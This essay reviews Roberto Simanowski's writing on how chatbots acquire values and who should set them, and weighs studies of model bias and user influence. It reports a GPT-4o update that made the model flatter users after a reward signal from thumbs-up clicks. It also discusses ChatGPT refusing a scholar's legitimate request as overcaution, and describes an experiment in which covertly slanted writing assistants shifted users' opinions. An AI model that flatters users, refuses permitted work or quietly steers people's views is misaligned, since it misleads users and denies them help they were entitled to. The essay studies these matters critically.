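# Roberto Simanowski on the values of chatbots and who should set them

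## Simanowski's work and how a chatbot acquires values

Roberto Simanowski, born in Cottbus in 1963, is a German literary and media scholar who writes about how digital technology affects culture and politics. In 2023 he turned to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which produce text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. He calls them *Sprachmaschinen*, language machines. He argues that a chatbot carries a moral outlook wherever people use it, and that nobody has a clear mandate to choose that outlook. According to the Universität Hamburg's *Prof. Dr. Roberto Simanowski (SP3)*, he wrote his doctoral thesis on mass culture around 1800 and his habilitation, the second thesis traditionally required of future professors in Germany, on art in digital media. He held professorships in German studies at Brown University and in media studies at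 Basel and the City University of Hong Kong, and from 1999 to 2014 he edited *dichtung-digital*, a journal on digital art and literature. Since 2018 he has worked mainly as an author and visiting fellow, in Berlin and at Harvard among other places.

### From self-driving cars to chatbots

Simanowski's interest in programmed values began with self-driving cars. *Todesalgorithmus* ("death algorithm"; Simanowski, 2020) considers a crash in which the car cannot avoid killing someone and can only select the victim. A human driver would swerve on reflex, but programmers have to give the car a rule beforehand, such as steering away from a child or away from pensioners. Simanowski points out that any such rule breaks the ban on offsetting one human life against another, which holds in Germany and many other states. Even so, he thinks it would be morally irresponsible not to introduce the cars, because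 they never tire or drive drunk and he expects them to cut accidents.

The book won the Tractatus prize for philosophical essays. In the preface, Simanowski says that he prefers stimulating thoughts to consistent ones and cares less about being right than about being heard. This is also relevant to his later texts, because he argues by analogy and telling examples and seldom considers how typical those examples are.

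In 2023 he extended the problem to language. He argued that once a machine does part of people's thinking and writing, somebody has to decide in advance which ways of talking are acceptable, something people had previously worked out case by case. ChatGPT, for example, refused to list abusive names for Germans, even when told that the list was for a critical study of national prejudice. This problem is similar enough to the car problem to explain why he moved from writing about traffic accidents to writing about chatbots. The analogy is loose, though, because a chatbot, unlike a car in the middle of a crash, has time to ask what the list is for.

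Four texts carry the argument about language machines:

- *ChatGPT und algorithmischer Kolonialismus*, published by the Humanistische Union, a German civil rights organisation, in 2023, sets out the worry that ChatGPT spreads Western values, and proposes classroom exercises in response.
- *Narrative der Weltbeglückung* (2023), in *Blätter für deutsche und internationale Politik*, a political monthly, adds the question of who should choose a chatbot's values and the charge that AI turns ethics into mathematics.
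- *Sprachmaschinen* (2025), his book-length "philosophy of artificial intelligence", extends the inquiry to authorship, truth and the user's independence.
- *Fortschrittsfalle KI* ("AI, the progress trap"), in the January 2026 issue of *Blätter*, draws on the book to argue for what he calls philosophical media literacy.

*Sprachmaschinen* has five chapters between its introduction and its outlook, and the third is about values. Schweitzer Online lists that chapter's title as "Werte-Export" (value export), with a subtitle about the moral "second education" of the language machine. It follows a chapter on the machine's mathematical way of thinking and precedes one on what happens to people whom the machine serves too eagerly. In his review of the book, *Die Sprachmaschine als kulturstiftendes Medium*, the media scholar Christian Filk (2026) describes the third chapter as being about how fine-tuning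 writes cultural values into language models, and whose values these are. The second and third chapters follow the order in which engineers build a chatbot, since they develop the statistical model before they shape its behavior.

### Where the values come in

A company begins by collecting text from web pages, books, articles and computer code. Its staff decide which sources to include, filter out or count more heavily. A collection that is mostly English, or mostly American, holds more of some opinions than of others before training begins, even though few of these decisions look like moral ones. Engineers filter for quality, duplicates and obscenity. In his first essay on ChatGPT, Simanowski called this step "education" (*Erziehung*) and held that whoever controls the training data controls how the AI sees the world.

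Developers then use the text to train a model that predicts what comes next. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each as a vector, a list of numbers that works like a position in space. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token that might come next. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to give higher probabilities to the tokens that actually came next in the text. Over billions of passages, the model learns which words tend to appear together. Simanowski explains this in a footnote to *Fortschrittsfalle KI* using the German word for abortion, which often appears near "pro-choice" and "pro-life".

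Simanowski concludes from this that the majority view in the training data always prevails in what the model writes. This is nearly right, but the model predicts each token from the text before it, so the majority that matters is the one in similar contexts. If the text so far reads like a sermon, the model will probably continue the sermon, even if sermons make up a tiny part of the training data. A freshly trained model can therefore continue a text in nearly any voice and from nearly any political side, but it has no settled voice of its own.

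Temperature, a setting that Simanowski discusses in both his first and his latest essay, determines how strictly the model sticks to the most likely words. If a sentence can continue with "right" or "wrong", and the model gives these probabilities of 70 and 30 per cent, then at temperature 1 it picks them in those proportions. Any other temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to one. At 0.5, the model picks "right" about 84 per cent of the time. Near zero, it picks "right" practically always, so a view with a 70 per cent share in the data becomes practically the only one in the output. Simanowski assumes that commercial chatbots run at low temperature, partly because a platitude is legally safer than a risky thesis. If they do, his point about the mainstream holds better for the finished product than for the underlying mathematics.

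At this stage the model only continues text. If asked a question, it may well reply with more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. To turn it into an assistant, the company trains it further on a much smaller set of example conversations, in which people have written the kind of answer the company wants. Engineers call this fine-tuning, and Simanowski calls it the second education (*Zweiterziehung*). The model still learns by predicting the next token, but from examples of ideal answers rather than from whatever people happened to write. Fine-tuning can take very little material. Simanowski's early example is PALMS, a method that Irene Solaiman and Christy Dennison of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, published in 2021. They wrote fewer than a hundred sample answers on sensitive topics, trained existing models on them, and measurably shifted what the models said.

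Writing example answers is slow, and people find it easier to judge answers, so reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) relies on their judgements. The model produces several answers to the same request, and a person ranks them. Engineers use many such rankings to train a second model, the reward model, to score each answer. In the usual version, the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their scores. Equal scores give a 50% chance, and the further A's score is above B's, the more likely the person is to prefer A. Engineers then train the chatbot to produce answers that score highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from how it behaved before this stage. Simanowski objects that nobody has to put into words why one answer is better.

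In his 2023 *Blätter* essay, Simanowski wrote of millions of users who rate the output. But Ouyang, Wu, Jiang and colleagues relied on about 40 contractors to rank outputs in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper that established the method for OpenAI's assistants. OpenAI hired the contractors through the freelance platform Upwork and the data company Scale AI. Most were English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. They agreed with one another on roughly 73 per cent of comparisons, so on more than a quarter of them the recorded preference depended on whom OpenAI had asked. Their written instructions told them to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when labelling training data.

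Users' votes sometimes influence a chatbot's training. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that an April update to its model GPT-4o had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The model began to flatter people, and the company withdrew the update within days. OpenAI judged that its changes, taken together, had weakened the main reward signal that had kept flattery in check. The crowd that Simanowski imagined in 2023 therefore influenced the training two years later, alongside a main signal that the company had designed. Chatbots now do some of the rating too. Anthropic stated in *Claude's new constitution* (2026) that its chatbot Claude uses the company's document on Claude's character and values to write training data and rank possible answers.

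That document is an example of written guidelines, a source of chatbot values that Simanowski's early essays hardly discuss. In such guidelines, a company sets out how its chatbot should behave, what it should refuse and which considerations should take priority when they conflict. Human raters can follow them, and so can a model that produces or grades training examples. This matters for Simanowski's purposes because guidelines have a publisher and a date, and anyone can dispute a particular sentence in them, whereas a bias in the training data has no author who could be held accountable.

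The last layer, the system prompt, is added after training. It is a text that the company, or a business that builds on its model, places before the conversation, usually out of the user's sight. It can assign the chatbot a role, a tone or a list of forbidden subjects. In 2023 Simanowski discussed this feature of GPT-4, then called the "system message", as a way for users to fine-tune the model's perspective. This is a loose use of "fine-tune", which technically means changing the model's weights. A system prompt does not change them, so the old behaviour returns when the prompt is removed.

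Simanowski describes the whole sequence with two terms, "numerical" and "normative". Freie Universität Berlin's *Roberto Simanowski joins echo as a visiting fellow in July* (2025) describes his project there as a study of the "numerical and normative status" of language models, where the numerical side is probability drawn from training data and the normative side is ethical alignment through fine-tuning. In *Fortschrittsfalle KI* he treats the two as methods of education, whose advantages and drawbacks pupils should learn to discuss. The distinction fits the first steps well but fits RLHF badly, because RLHF belongs to the normative side but gets its norms by counting preferences. Simanowski seems to have sensed this, because in 2023 he grouped RLHF with the training data, as another way of deriving values from what people happen to think. Filk complains that he hardly distinguishes between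 models, architectures and training methods, and finds this acceptable in a work of philosophy but a possible problem for teachers who want to use it. It is also a problem for the argument about values, because the steps differ in who decides and in how easily anyone can reverse the decision.

### The medium and its message

Simanowski's interest in how a chatbot acquires values goes back to Marshall McLuhan, the Canadian media theorist who wrote in the 1960s that "the medium is the message". McLuhan meant that a medium changes people's lives by existing and being used, largely regardless of the content it carries. He compared content to the juicy piece of meat that a burglar brings to distract the watchdog. In the *Blätter* essay, Simanowski separates a medium's obvious message from its hidden one. The car's obvious message is that individuals can travel on their own, while its hidden message,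 which nobody planned, is the suburb. A media scholar who studies photography therefore looks at how the camera changes the way people see, rather than at what is in the pictures.

Simanowski thinks content matters again with language machines. A printing press is neutral on the Bible and gun laws, so a printed page expresses its author's outlook, and the next author may hold the opposite one. A chatbot's outlook is part of the medium itself and is present wherever the chatbot is used. In *Fortschrittsfalle KI*, he discusses McLuhan alongside Martin Heidegger, whose term *Gestell* (roughly, "enframing") he uses for the way technology positions people so that they hardly consider acting in ways other than those it suggests. He also explains this more plainly with the proverb about the man with a hammer who keeps looking for nails.

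The training steps make the simple form of this extension of McLuhan harder to defend. Cars lead to suburbs whatever the manufacturer intends, but a company can change much of a chatbot's outlook with a modest set of examples or a paragraph in the system prompt, without changing the medium. In the 2023 essay, Simanowski reports experiments in which retuning a chatbot's politics took little time or money, and he expects such retuning to become a new front in the culture wars. Still, a chatbot's values have to be set somehow, and if the company does nothing, they come from the training text. Simanowski offers two candidates for AI's real message in that essay, each with a "perhaps". One is the mathematisation of ethics. The other, which follows more directly from the way companies build chatbots, is that people must now lay down things they never had to lay down before.

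## The argument that every chatbot carries a moral outlook

Simanowski never lays out his argument as a chain of premises. He made it in three short texts of 2023. Two are the essays on ChatGPT, and the third is an account of his first conversation with it, which Tuschling, Sudmann and Dotzler printed in *ChatGPT und andere »Quatschmaschinen«* (2023), a collection of scholars' early exchanges with chatbots. Put in order, the argument runs like this:

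1. Automation requires standardisation. When a machine takes over a task, it does the task in the same way for everybody, and somebody has to settle that way beforehand.
2. A language model automates part of thinking and writing, and it chooses words by their probability. It therefore standardises towards what most of its training data say.
3. The outlook of a printed book varies with its author, but a chatbot's outlook belongs to the medium itself.
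4. The medium exports this outlook to every place where people use it, and most of them do not notice.

In Blätter für deutsche und internationale Politik he writes that this standardising happens as long as the underlying data are the same and nobody brings in variation from outside, for instance with a clever prompt. Most users probably add no such variation, since they ask plain questions and take the first answer.

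Müller and Fürstenberg (2025) reach a similar view from the technical side. In *Der Sprachsgebrauchsautomat*, a paper for teachers and scholars of German, they argue that GPT replaces meaning with probability of occurrence, writes text that is literally average, and entrenches the mainstream.

### How far the majority decides

Simanowski gives no figures for the standardising, but the invented split of 70 to 30 makes the claim easier to check. At temperature 1 the output is as divided as the texts were, so there is no standardising. The leading answer's share rises to 84 per cent at temperature 0.5 and to about 99 per cent at 0.2, where the model raises both probabilities to the fifth power and rescales them to add up to 1.

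So prediction suppresses minority answers only if somebody chooses a low temperature. Simanowski writes of the majority, but a low temperature favours the most common answer even when it falls short of a majority. If three answers have 40, 35 and 25 per cent of the texts, a temperature of 0.2 raises the first to about 62 per cent and cuts the third to about 6.

The example is greatly simplified. A real opinion takes many words, and each word changes the odds of the next. The most important omission is fine-tuning, which starts from the majority in the data but can turn odds of 70 to 30 into 5 to 95. The computer scientist Benno Stein, in the volume that Tuschling and colleagues edited, described ChatGPT as "merely" a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further on a few tens of thousands of examples.

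Simanowski came across the difficulty in that first conversation. On 12 February 2023 he asked ChatGPT whether AI promotes a kind of mainstream culture, and then whether the winner would not take it all. ChatGPT agreed. This is weak evidence, because a chatbot has no special insight into its own workings and tends to go along with whoever is asking. Simanowski gives the same warning in his January 2026 essay and therefore advises against leading questions.

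ChatGPT's answers struck Simanowski as remarkably politically correct, and he wondered whether most people already thought the way liberals would wish them to or OpenAI had intervened. He leaned towards the second explanation. But if he was right, the majority view in the training data had not prevailed in ChatGPT, the chatbot he was using to show that it does.

By 2026 Simanowski had separated the two things. The questions he wants pupils to discuss include what happens to minority positions when the statistical majority is in charge, and who removes the incorrect speech that statistics lead the machine to produce, and with what political mandate. This is a better account than his 2023 one. It also changes who can be blamed, since a company that corrects the crowd has made choices that people can hold it responsible for.

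It is less clear that the outlook comes from the medium itself. In the same essay, Simanowski mentions that one language model approved of giving Columbus Day the second name "Indigenous Peoples' Day", while another withheld comment. If all language models shared an outlook because of the technology, in the way that cars lead to suburbs, the two should have agreed. Each model seems instead to have its own outlook, much as each newspaper has its own editorial line.

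This argument depends a good deal on calling the chatbot a medium. In a keynote lecture, the Potsdam linguist Schlangen (2026) listed Simanowski's "medium" as one of many current answers to the question of who is speaking when a chatbot writes. Other scholars on his list call language models mirrors, role-players or normal technology. On the role-player view, the model can produce many characters, and the moral outlook belongs to whichever one the company has made the default.

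Simanowski could accept most of this and keep his conclusion. A newspaper's readers usually know its politics, and they can buy another paper. He compares a chatbot's outlook to an accent that nobody can hear, and he worries that users do not know whose views they are getting. That worry is justified if each chatbot has some outlook and most of its users take that outlook for plain information.

### The alignment dilemma

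If every chatbot ends up with an outlook, somebody has to answer for it, and Simanowski sees a dilemma in this. He states it most briefly in the volume edited by Tuschling and colleagues, where he says that we do not know which values to give the language machine but know that we cannot leave it without any. He thinks engineers can steer the model fairly precisely but lack a reason to steer it one way rather than another.

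Simanowski thinks doing nothing doesn't solve the problem, because the chatbot would then reflect the views of the majority in its data. He adds that this would probably be undesirable even if that majority matched the majority of humanity. He does not say why, but the obvious reason is that a majority can be wrong, and minorities usually suffer when it is.

People disagree about what doing nothing would mean. Simanowski reports in Blätter that some are content if every text on the internet counts equally. Others object that this favours the young white men who dominate the internet, and want to reweight the data to match the offline population. Supporters of "decolonial computing" reply that the offline population has its own inequalities of power, which the reweighted data would reproduce. Each position requires somebody to decide what a fair sample is, so each is already a form of alignment.

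Simanowski's claim that nobody can leave a chatbot unaligned holds up well, and there is a stronger reason for it than the one he gives. Any set of example answers that turns a raw model into an assistant reflects a position on when to advise, when to warn and when to stay out. Even staying out implies a position, since a chatbot that withholds comment on Columbus Day treats the holiday as a matter on which reasonable people differ, and some of those people would deny that.

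The claim that we do not know which values to choose is weaker. Nobody has a complete and agreed list, but that does not make every value equally doubtful, and Simanowski himself is confident about two.

### Universal values and Western ones

In his essay for the Humanistische Union, Simanowski accepts bodily integrity and individual self-determination as universal values, even against cultural traditions such as genital mutilation and the rule that women must wear a veil. He says the views of cultures begin to diverge over individualism. Citing the philosophers Serene Khader and Charles Taylor, he regards economic independence and liberation from traditional constraints as a kind of "Enlightenment liberalism", a Western particularism presented as universal. He concludes that it would be better to set aside the question of universal values and look for regional solutions, but that a technology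 which carries the same values everywhere rules this out.

Simanowski's distinction between the universal and the Western does not hold as he draws it. A woman who refuses a compulsory veil in the name of self-determination is also freeing herself from a traditional constraint, so her refusal is universal under one of his headings and Western under the other.

His reasoning is also inconsistent. He denies that individualism is universal because cultures disagree about it. But cultures also disagree about genital mutilation, or he would have no tradition to defend bodily integrity against. If disagreement makes a value particular, bodily integrity is particular too. If not, he needs another argument that individualism isn't universal, and the essay offers only the two citations.

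In the later essay in Blätter, Simanowski discusses a proposal by Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, to let each user decide how much nudity and violence to see. Simanowski calls this "self-governance" a deeply Western approach, because it frees the individual as far as possible from the surrounding culture and its beliefs. This makes the problem worse, because it is hard to see how self-governance can be deeply Western if self-determination is universal.

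Simanowski would do better to draw a narrower distinction, between the claim that nobody may force a person into a way of life and the claim that people live better when they depend less on their families and traditions. Someone can accept the first without the second. The first limits coercion, and it protects a woman who chooses the veil as much as one who rejects it. The second is an ideal of how to live, and it is much easier to argue that this ideal is Western.

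We can also use the distinction to judge a chatbot's advice. Suppose a user writes that her parents want her to turn down a job abroad and stay near them. A chatbot that nudges her either to put her career first or to stay has taken sides between two ways of life. A chatbot that tells her the decision is hers has mostly kept to the limit on coercion, but not entirely, because in some families people would find it odd to describe this as one person's decision. The distinction is therefore clearer in principle than it will ever be in a chatbot's advice, but at least it doesn't classify the same act both ways.

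### Value export and the people who receive it

Spreading a value that holds for everybody is not obviously wrong, so Simanowski's charge of colonialism has to be about the rest of the outlook.

He thinks technology has always exported culture. In the Humanistische Union essay, the car exports individualism in how people travel, the telephone brings private conversation into communal cultures, and the microwave brings hasty eating. AI exports more than earlier technology did. A self-driving car spreads a style of driving as well as individual transport, because it doesn't leave the driving to the driver. Similarly, a chatbot that explains the world spreads a view of it, as when GPT-3 summarised an Australian gun-control bill from an American point of view.

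In the book he calls this "cultural imperialism by means of AI", a phrase Filk quotes in his review. Filk connects it with Simanowski's image of the language machine as a melting pot that turns world literature into a single "world text". Goethe had hoped world literature would be a conversation between cultures, but in the melting pot texts lose the marks of the culture they came from. On Filk's reading, the result favours Western, English-speaking and liberal values.

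Filk doubts that the effect is as strong as Simanowski believes. He points out that postcolonial media studies have shown that people never simply adopt a technology, but change it as they use it. He suggests that people can resist the world text with local models, other training data and subversive prompts, and he complains that Simanowski hints at such possibilities without working them out.

This is a good objection to the idea that values take effect as soon as they arrive, like a software update. It works less well against Simanowski's complaint that most users do not suspect that a chatbot's ordinary answer leans one way. People can adapt a microwave to their own cooking because they can see what it does to the food, but a user who does not suspect a lean has no reason to write a subversive prompt. Local models do not depend on individual users noticing the lean, though someone has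 to pay for them and collect enough text in the local language. Experiments are needed to determine how far people adapt chatbots and how far chatbots change people.

Filk's other objection is harder to answer. He writes that non-Western perspectives are largely missing from *Sprachmaschinen*, so a Western author is making the charge of cultural imperialism from a Western point of view. He asks how people in the Global South see the matter, and whether they have their own models, uses and criticisms. Simanowski did at least point to the *AI Decolonial Manyfesto* in his 2023 essay for the Humanistische Union. In that 2022 statement, AI ethicists demand that every historically marginalised community have a voice in AI.

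The gap matters because whether advice to live independently is an imposition or a relief depends on who receives it, and a father and his daughter in the same house may well disagree. Simanowski treats each culture as if it held a single view. Filk also notes that the book hardly mentions translation or access for disabled people, and he asks whether chatbots might empower marginalised groups as well as subject them. "Export" fairly describes where the values come from, but "imperialism" is a claim about how they arrive, and Simanowski has not shown this because he offers no evidence from the people concerned.

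### Refusals and the charge of paternalism

Western users can feel the same pressure. Simanowski mentions in Blätter that the writing assistant in Google Docs suggests "chairperson" when somebody types "chairman", and "mail carrier" for "mailman". Users can ignore those suggestions, but ChatGPT went further when it refused to list abusive names for Germans for a study of national prejudice. According to its reply, its purpose was to promote respectful and factual communication, which ruled out demeaning anybody for their nationality, ethnicity or any other characteristic.

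This exchange would probably have gone differently between two people. A librarian might hesitate over the request, but help after hearing what the list was for. Simanowski fears that automation ends this kind of negotiation. Other people have already made the decision before the user says anything.

"Paternalism" is a slightly loose word for this. Strictly, it means restricting people for their own good, and the refusal protected Germans, not the person asking. It feels paternalistic because an adult gave a reason and it made no difference.

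There is still a good case for guardrails. A chatbot usually cannot check what a user tells it, and a bully can type the scholar's sentence about national prejudice just as easily. Because the same model answers millions of people, its response to one user is in effect a rule for everyone who sends a similar message. For some requests, such as instructions for making a nerve agent, one malicious user in a million is reason enough to refuse. A list of rude names for Germans poses very little risk, since any slang dictionary has one.

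Simanowski does not want a chatbot without guardrails either. In his 2026 essay, he describes a model recommending a cosmetics set as a present for girls and an experiment kit for boys, the kind of result statistics produce when nobody intervenes. He also writes that contradicting people is always better than cancelling them. Applied to his own example, this would mean providing the list with a comment on where the names come from. According to Universität Jena's *Abendvortrag "Der neue Teufelspakt mit der KI und seine Allmählichkeitsschäden"*, the announcement of a lecture he was to give in November 2026, he would explain why we must protect ourselves above all from ourselves. That is close to a definition of paternalism, although he may mean protection that people choose for themselves.

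His example also conflates fixing a rule in advance with ignoring the situation, though a company can write a fixed rule that takes the situation into account. The problem with the refused list was that the rule made no allowance for the user's reason, and companies have since moved towards rules that do. In February 2025 OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public document on how its models should behave, and committed itself to letting people explore controversial subjects without arbitrary restrictions. It also changed its training with GPT-5, in August 2025. Earlier models had been trained to sort requests into those to answer and those to refuse. OpenAI trained GPT-5 to give the most helpful answer that was still safe, which might mean explaining something in general terms and leaving out the dangerous details.

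Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude treats needless refusal as a real drawback, not as the safe choice. Under it, Claude should imagine everyone who might plausibly send a given message and choose the response that would work best as a policy for all of them. This answers the complaint about the scholar's list fairly well, because most people who say they are studying prejudice probably are, and the few who are lying gain very little.

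The new method does not settle who has the right to set a chatbot's values. The company still decides which reasons count, how much harm is too much and what a safe answer looks like. In one respect the method makes Simanowski's worry more pressing. Users who get a flat refusal can see where the company has drawn the line and argue with it, as he did, but if they get a helpful answer with something missing, they may never find out that there was a line.

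## What experiments and trials of chatbots show

Experiments can show whether a chatbot is biased and whether its users notice. Simanowski's 2023 texts rely on four studies, which examine GPT-3's bias towards American values, how much material it takes to change a model's values, ChatGPT's political leanings, and how a slanted writing assistant affects its users. All four tested OpenAI models that the company has since replaced several times, so their figures describe GPT-3 and the first ChatGPT, not the chatbots of 2026.

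### GPT-3's American accent

Simanowski's favourite example comes from *The Ghost in the Machine has an American accent* (2022), by Johnson, Panai and colleagues. The seven researchers, who together had ties to more than ten countries, chose texts with a clear moral position and had GPT-3 summarise them, sometimes in words a second-grader would understand. A summary should keep the original's position, so any change is easy to spot. The researchers then compared the changes with national opinion, mostly using the World Values Survey, which has polled people in many countries since 1981.

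One text was a section of Australia's firearms act, which treats gun ownership as a privilege that depends on public safety. GPT-3's summary claimed that the government wanted to ban all guns. It warned of confiscation and the end of the right to self-defence, and urged Australians to tell their representatives to vote against "this bill". The researchers had used an existing act, and only GPT-3 called it a bill. Simanowski, who cites the case to warn readers about the model's influence, also describes the text as a draft law, both in his essay for the Humanistische Union and in Blätter für deutsche und internationale Politik. He seems to have picked up the mistake from GPT-3.

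Other GPT-3 summaries also changed the original text's position. GPT-3 turned a speech by Angela Merkel about Germany's duties to refugees into a call for limits on immigration, and its summary of a United Nations text on women's reproductive choices leaned against abortion. Simanowski does not mention the tests in which the model kept the original position, as it did with a speech by Tarana Burke, the founder of #MeToo. It did best on a UNESCO text about AI and the climate. With a Colombian indigenous manifesto, it mostly repeated the input.

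Johnson and colleagues ran each test only three to five times, because of cost and limits on access. Almost every batch contained at least one summary that changed the text's position, and more often two or three. This shows that the problem was real, but not how common it was. If three out of five summaries change the position, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate is about 15 to 95 per cent. The researchers also picked the texts and judged the results themselves, and they had no model trained on different data for comparison.

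The researchers attribute the changes to the training data, which were 93 per cent English. English made up about 45 per cent of the web at the time and is the first language of about 5 per cent of the world's people. This makes an English-speaking bias very plausible, although English text is not necessarily American. They also found that the changes were often smaller when the original author was American. Even so, GPT-3 completely failed to reproduce the position Malcolm X took in a speech.

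The survey figures fit the explanation less well. Johnson and colleagues say that many of the changes were towards the dominant values of the United States, but several of the American views they cite are minority views. In 2019, 47 per cent of Americans thought that protecting the right to own guns mattered more than controlling ownership. An average of about 44 per cent across several surveys distrusted the women's movement, and 32 per cent thought immigration raised unemployment. Majorities in both countries preferred freedom to security, though the American majority was much larger.

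This is another problem for Simanowski's rule that the majority in the data always prevails. Much online writing about gun laws probably comes from campaigners, who tell readers to contact their representatives. GPT-3 may have learned to write like the people who write most about guns, who aren't necessarily typical Americans.

*Measuring the Machine* (2026) revisits the experiment and argues that GPT-3 "reweighted the moral logic" to match its training data rather than simply misreading the texts. The firearms summary supports this reading, but other results look more like incompetence than American values. GPT-3 struggled to write Lithuanian at all. When given a French passage by Simone de Beauvoir on how men like women to resist before they give in, it summarised the passage as a call to rape.

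### ChatGPT's politics

ChatGPT seemed to lean the other way. For *The Political Biases of ChatGPT* (2023), David Rozado gave it 15 political orientation tests, which classify people's politics by their answers. Fourteen were in English and one was in Spanish. The Manhattan Institute (2023), a conservative American think tank that published a brief by Rozado on the same work, reported that 14 of the 15 tests classed ChatGPT's answers as left-leaning. Rozado also found that ChatGPT was more likely to flag negative comments as hateful when they were about some demographic groups than when they were about others.

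Within about a year, one study on Simanowski's list found that GPT-3 produced arguments against gun control, and another found that ChatGPT leaned left. The comparison is rough because GPT-3 was summarising a law and ChatGPT was filling in a questionnaire. But ChatGPT had been through much more training as an assistant, which may well explain part of the difference. If so, a model's political outlook depends more on how the company trained it than on the technology itself.

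A questionnaire is also an odd way to find out what a chatbot tells people. *Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?*, a critique of such research, points out that nobody has clearly defined what a chatbot's "opinion" is. Researchers can also create an opinion by accident if they discard answers in which the chatbot declines to take sides. According to the critique, the most important kind of bias is the kind that appears in regular use. This seems right, because people ask chatbots to explain a law or draft a letter far more often than to complete a political quiz.

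Wording can distort the results too. For Brookings' *The politics of AI*, researchers tested ChatGPT in April 2023 with pairs of opposite statements and told it to answer only "Support" or "Not support". If a chatbot supports both statements in a pair, it is just agreeing with whatever it is given, which a researcher who used only one of them would record as a political view. The researchers put every statement in a new chat to keep earlier answers from affecting later ones, and checked that the order of each pair made no difference. However, the forced choice rules out the balanced answer that a chatbot might give an ordinary user.

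### How easily a company can change the values

How much work it takes to change a chatbot's values matters for Simanowski's question of who should choose them. In an experiment reported in *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets* (2021), Solaiman and Dennison found that it took little. They first wrote down positions on eight sensitive subjects, including health, injustice, relationships and terrorism. They then put together 80 questions with sample answers of 40 to 340 words, most of them on broad topics such as history and science. Only ten questions targeted subjects on which the language model had done badly, such as what makes a person beautiful. In the sample answer to that question, they explained that standards of beauty differ between people, cultures and generations.

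They trained GPT-3 models of several sizes on these 80 answers. To check whether good prose alone improved the results, they trained other copies on 100 passages from books and Wikipedia. Human raters, who did not know which model had written what, scored new answers from 1 to 5 for how well they matched the chosen positions. The models trained on the 80 answers scored clearly higher than both the originals and the comparison models, and the largest models improved most. Of the 40 test questions, 34 had no close counterpart in the training set, so the models had learned more than a few set replies. The largest model did about as well as before on most tests of general ability.

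Simanowski oversimplified when he told readers of the Humanistische Union that this experiment easily moved a racist AI to politically correct speech. The researchers dealt with much more than racism, and the training left some stereotypes in place and introduced others. When they had the models complete sentences about religious groups, the largest retrained model no longer linked Muslims with Islamism, but smaller ones still produced "terrorism". For Jews, the retrained models replaced slurs with a stereotype about intelligence.

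In another respect, the experiment supports Simanowski more than his summary suggests. Solaiman and Dennison worked only in American English and wrote their positions from an American point of view. They warn that the method may work less well for cultures that the original training data barely cover, because the model probably draws on what it learned from that data. If so, a company could quite easily make a model more liberal or more conservative in the American sense, but would have much more trouble giving it the outlook of a small language community. But some of the positions written from that American viewpoint include instructions not to impose one standard of beauty or family life on everyone.

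Rozado tried the opposite political direction. Marginal Revolution's *RightWingGPT* (2023) quotes him as saying that he trained a model from the GPT-3 family to favour traditional family values, low taxes and small government. His model and ChatGPT had a recent common predecessor, but he did not retrain ChatGPT itself. According to the Manhattan Institute's *The Perils of Political and Demographic Biases Embedded in AI Systems*, the model consistently gave right-leaning answers to political questions, and the computing cost only $300. Although that figure excludes the work of designing the project and preparing the examples, Simanowski is right that such retuning is cheap.

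Fine-tuning does not always work, however. The fourth study on his list also tried it, but the models did not consistently express the intended opinion, so the study used hidden instructions instead.

### What a slanted assistant does to its users

In that study, *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people in the United States to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The others had an assistant, based on a version of GPT-3, that suggested how their text might continue. The researchers had secretly instructed one group's assistant to argue that social media is good and the other group's to argue that it is bad. Participants could accept the suggestions word by word or ignore them. Afterwards they answered a survey about their own views, and 500 other people judged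 the opinions in the posts.

People with an assistant were about twice as likely as those without one to argue for the side it favoured. Convenience explained some of this effect, which was largest among those who finished quickly. But the effect remained among people who spent four to six minutes on the task, and participants on average wrote 63 per cent of their sentences without accepting any suggestion.

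The survey answers changed less. Of those who wrote alone, 35 per cent said that social media was good for society, compared with 45 per cent of those whose assistant had praised it. Each assistant shifted opinion towards the view it promoted by about a fifth of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. This is a small effect by the usual standards, though not a trivial one for a task that took about six minutes.

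Simanowski calls users "unsuspecting", which fits these results well. When the assistant agreed with participants, only 10 per cent noticed that its suggestions were one-sided. Even when it disagreed, only 30 per cent noticed, and more than half called the suggestions balanced and reasonable. Most participants did not think the assistant had affected their argument.

His other claims go further than the experiment. In Blätter, he cites it to support the statement that language AI determines people's thinking through the values it contains, but "determines" is too strong for a shift of ten percentage points. The researchers also introduced the slant themselves, so it did not come from the model's own values. They had to repeat their instruction throughout the text because GPT-3 otherwise tended to follow participants who argued strongly for the other side.

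In the volume edited by Tuschling and colleagues, Simanowski calls the influence of language AI on its users' views a commonplace of AI research, but cites only the study by Jakesch and colleagues. They describe their results as initial evidence. They tested one topic, chosen because few people have fixed views on it, in a single session with an assistant much more one-sided than most people would use. They expected the change of opinion to be temporary. They also say the real effect could be larger because people use these programs repeatedly and millions use the same one. The experiment cannot show which of these considerations matters more.

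### Whether people become more alike

For Simanowski's argument about standardisation to hold, chatbots must make people think and write more alike, and influencing people does not necessarily do that. In the same experiment, the posts written with each assistant moved about 0.29, on a scale from −1 to 1, away from those written without one, but in opposite directions, so the two groups moved apart. If everyone had used the same assistant, opinion would have moved in one direction, although people could still have disagreed as much as before.

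The outcome therefore depends on whether the chatbots people use share an outlook. Simanowski reported in 2023 that the right-wing network Gab was working on an alternative to ChatGPT and that the search engine Brave already had a right-leaning chatbot. Such products make a single mainstream less likely and political division more likely. Simanowski fears both a mainstream culture and the filter bubble, where people meet only views they already hold. Both could happen if, for instance, chatbots differed on party politics but shared assumptions about family or work. He would need evidence for each.

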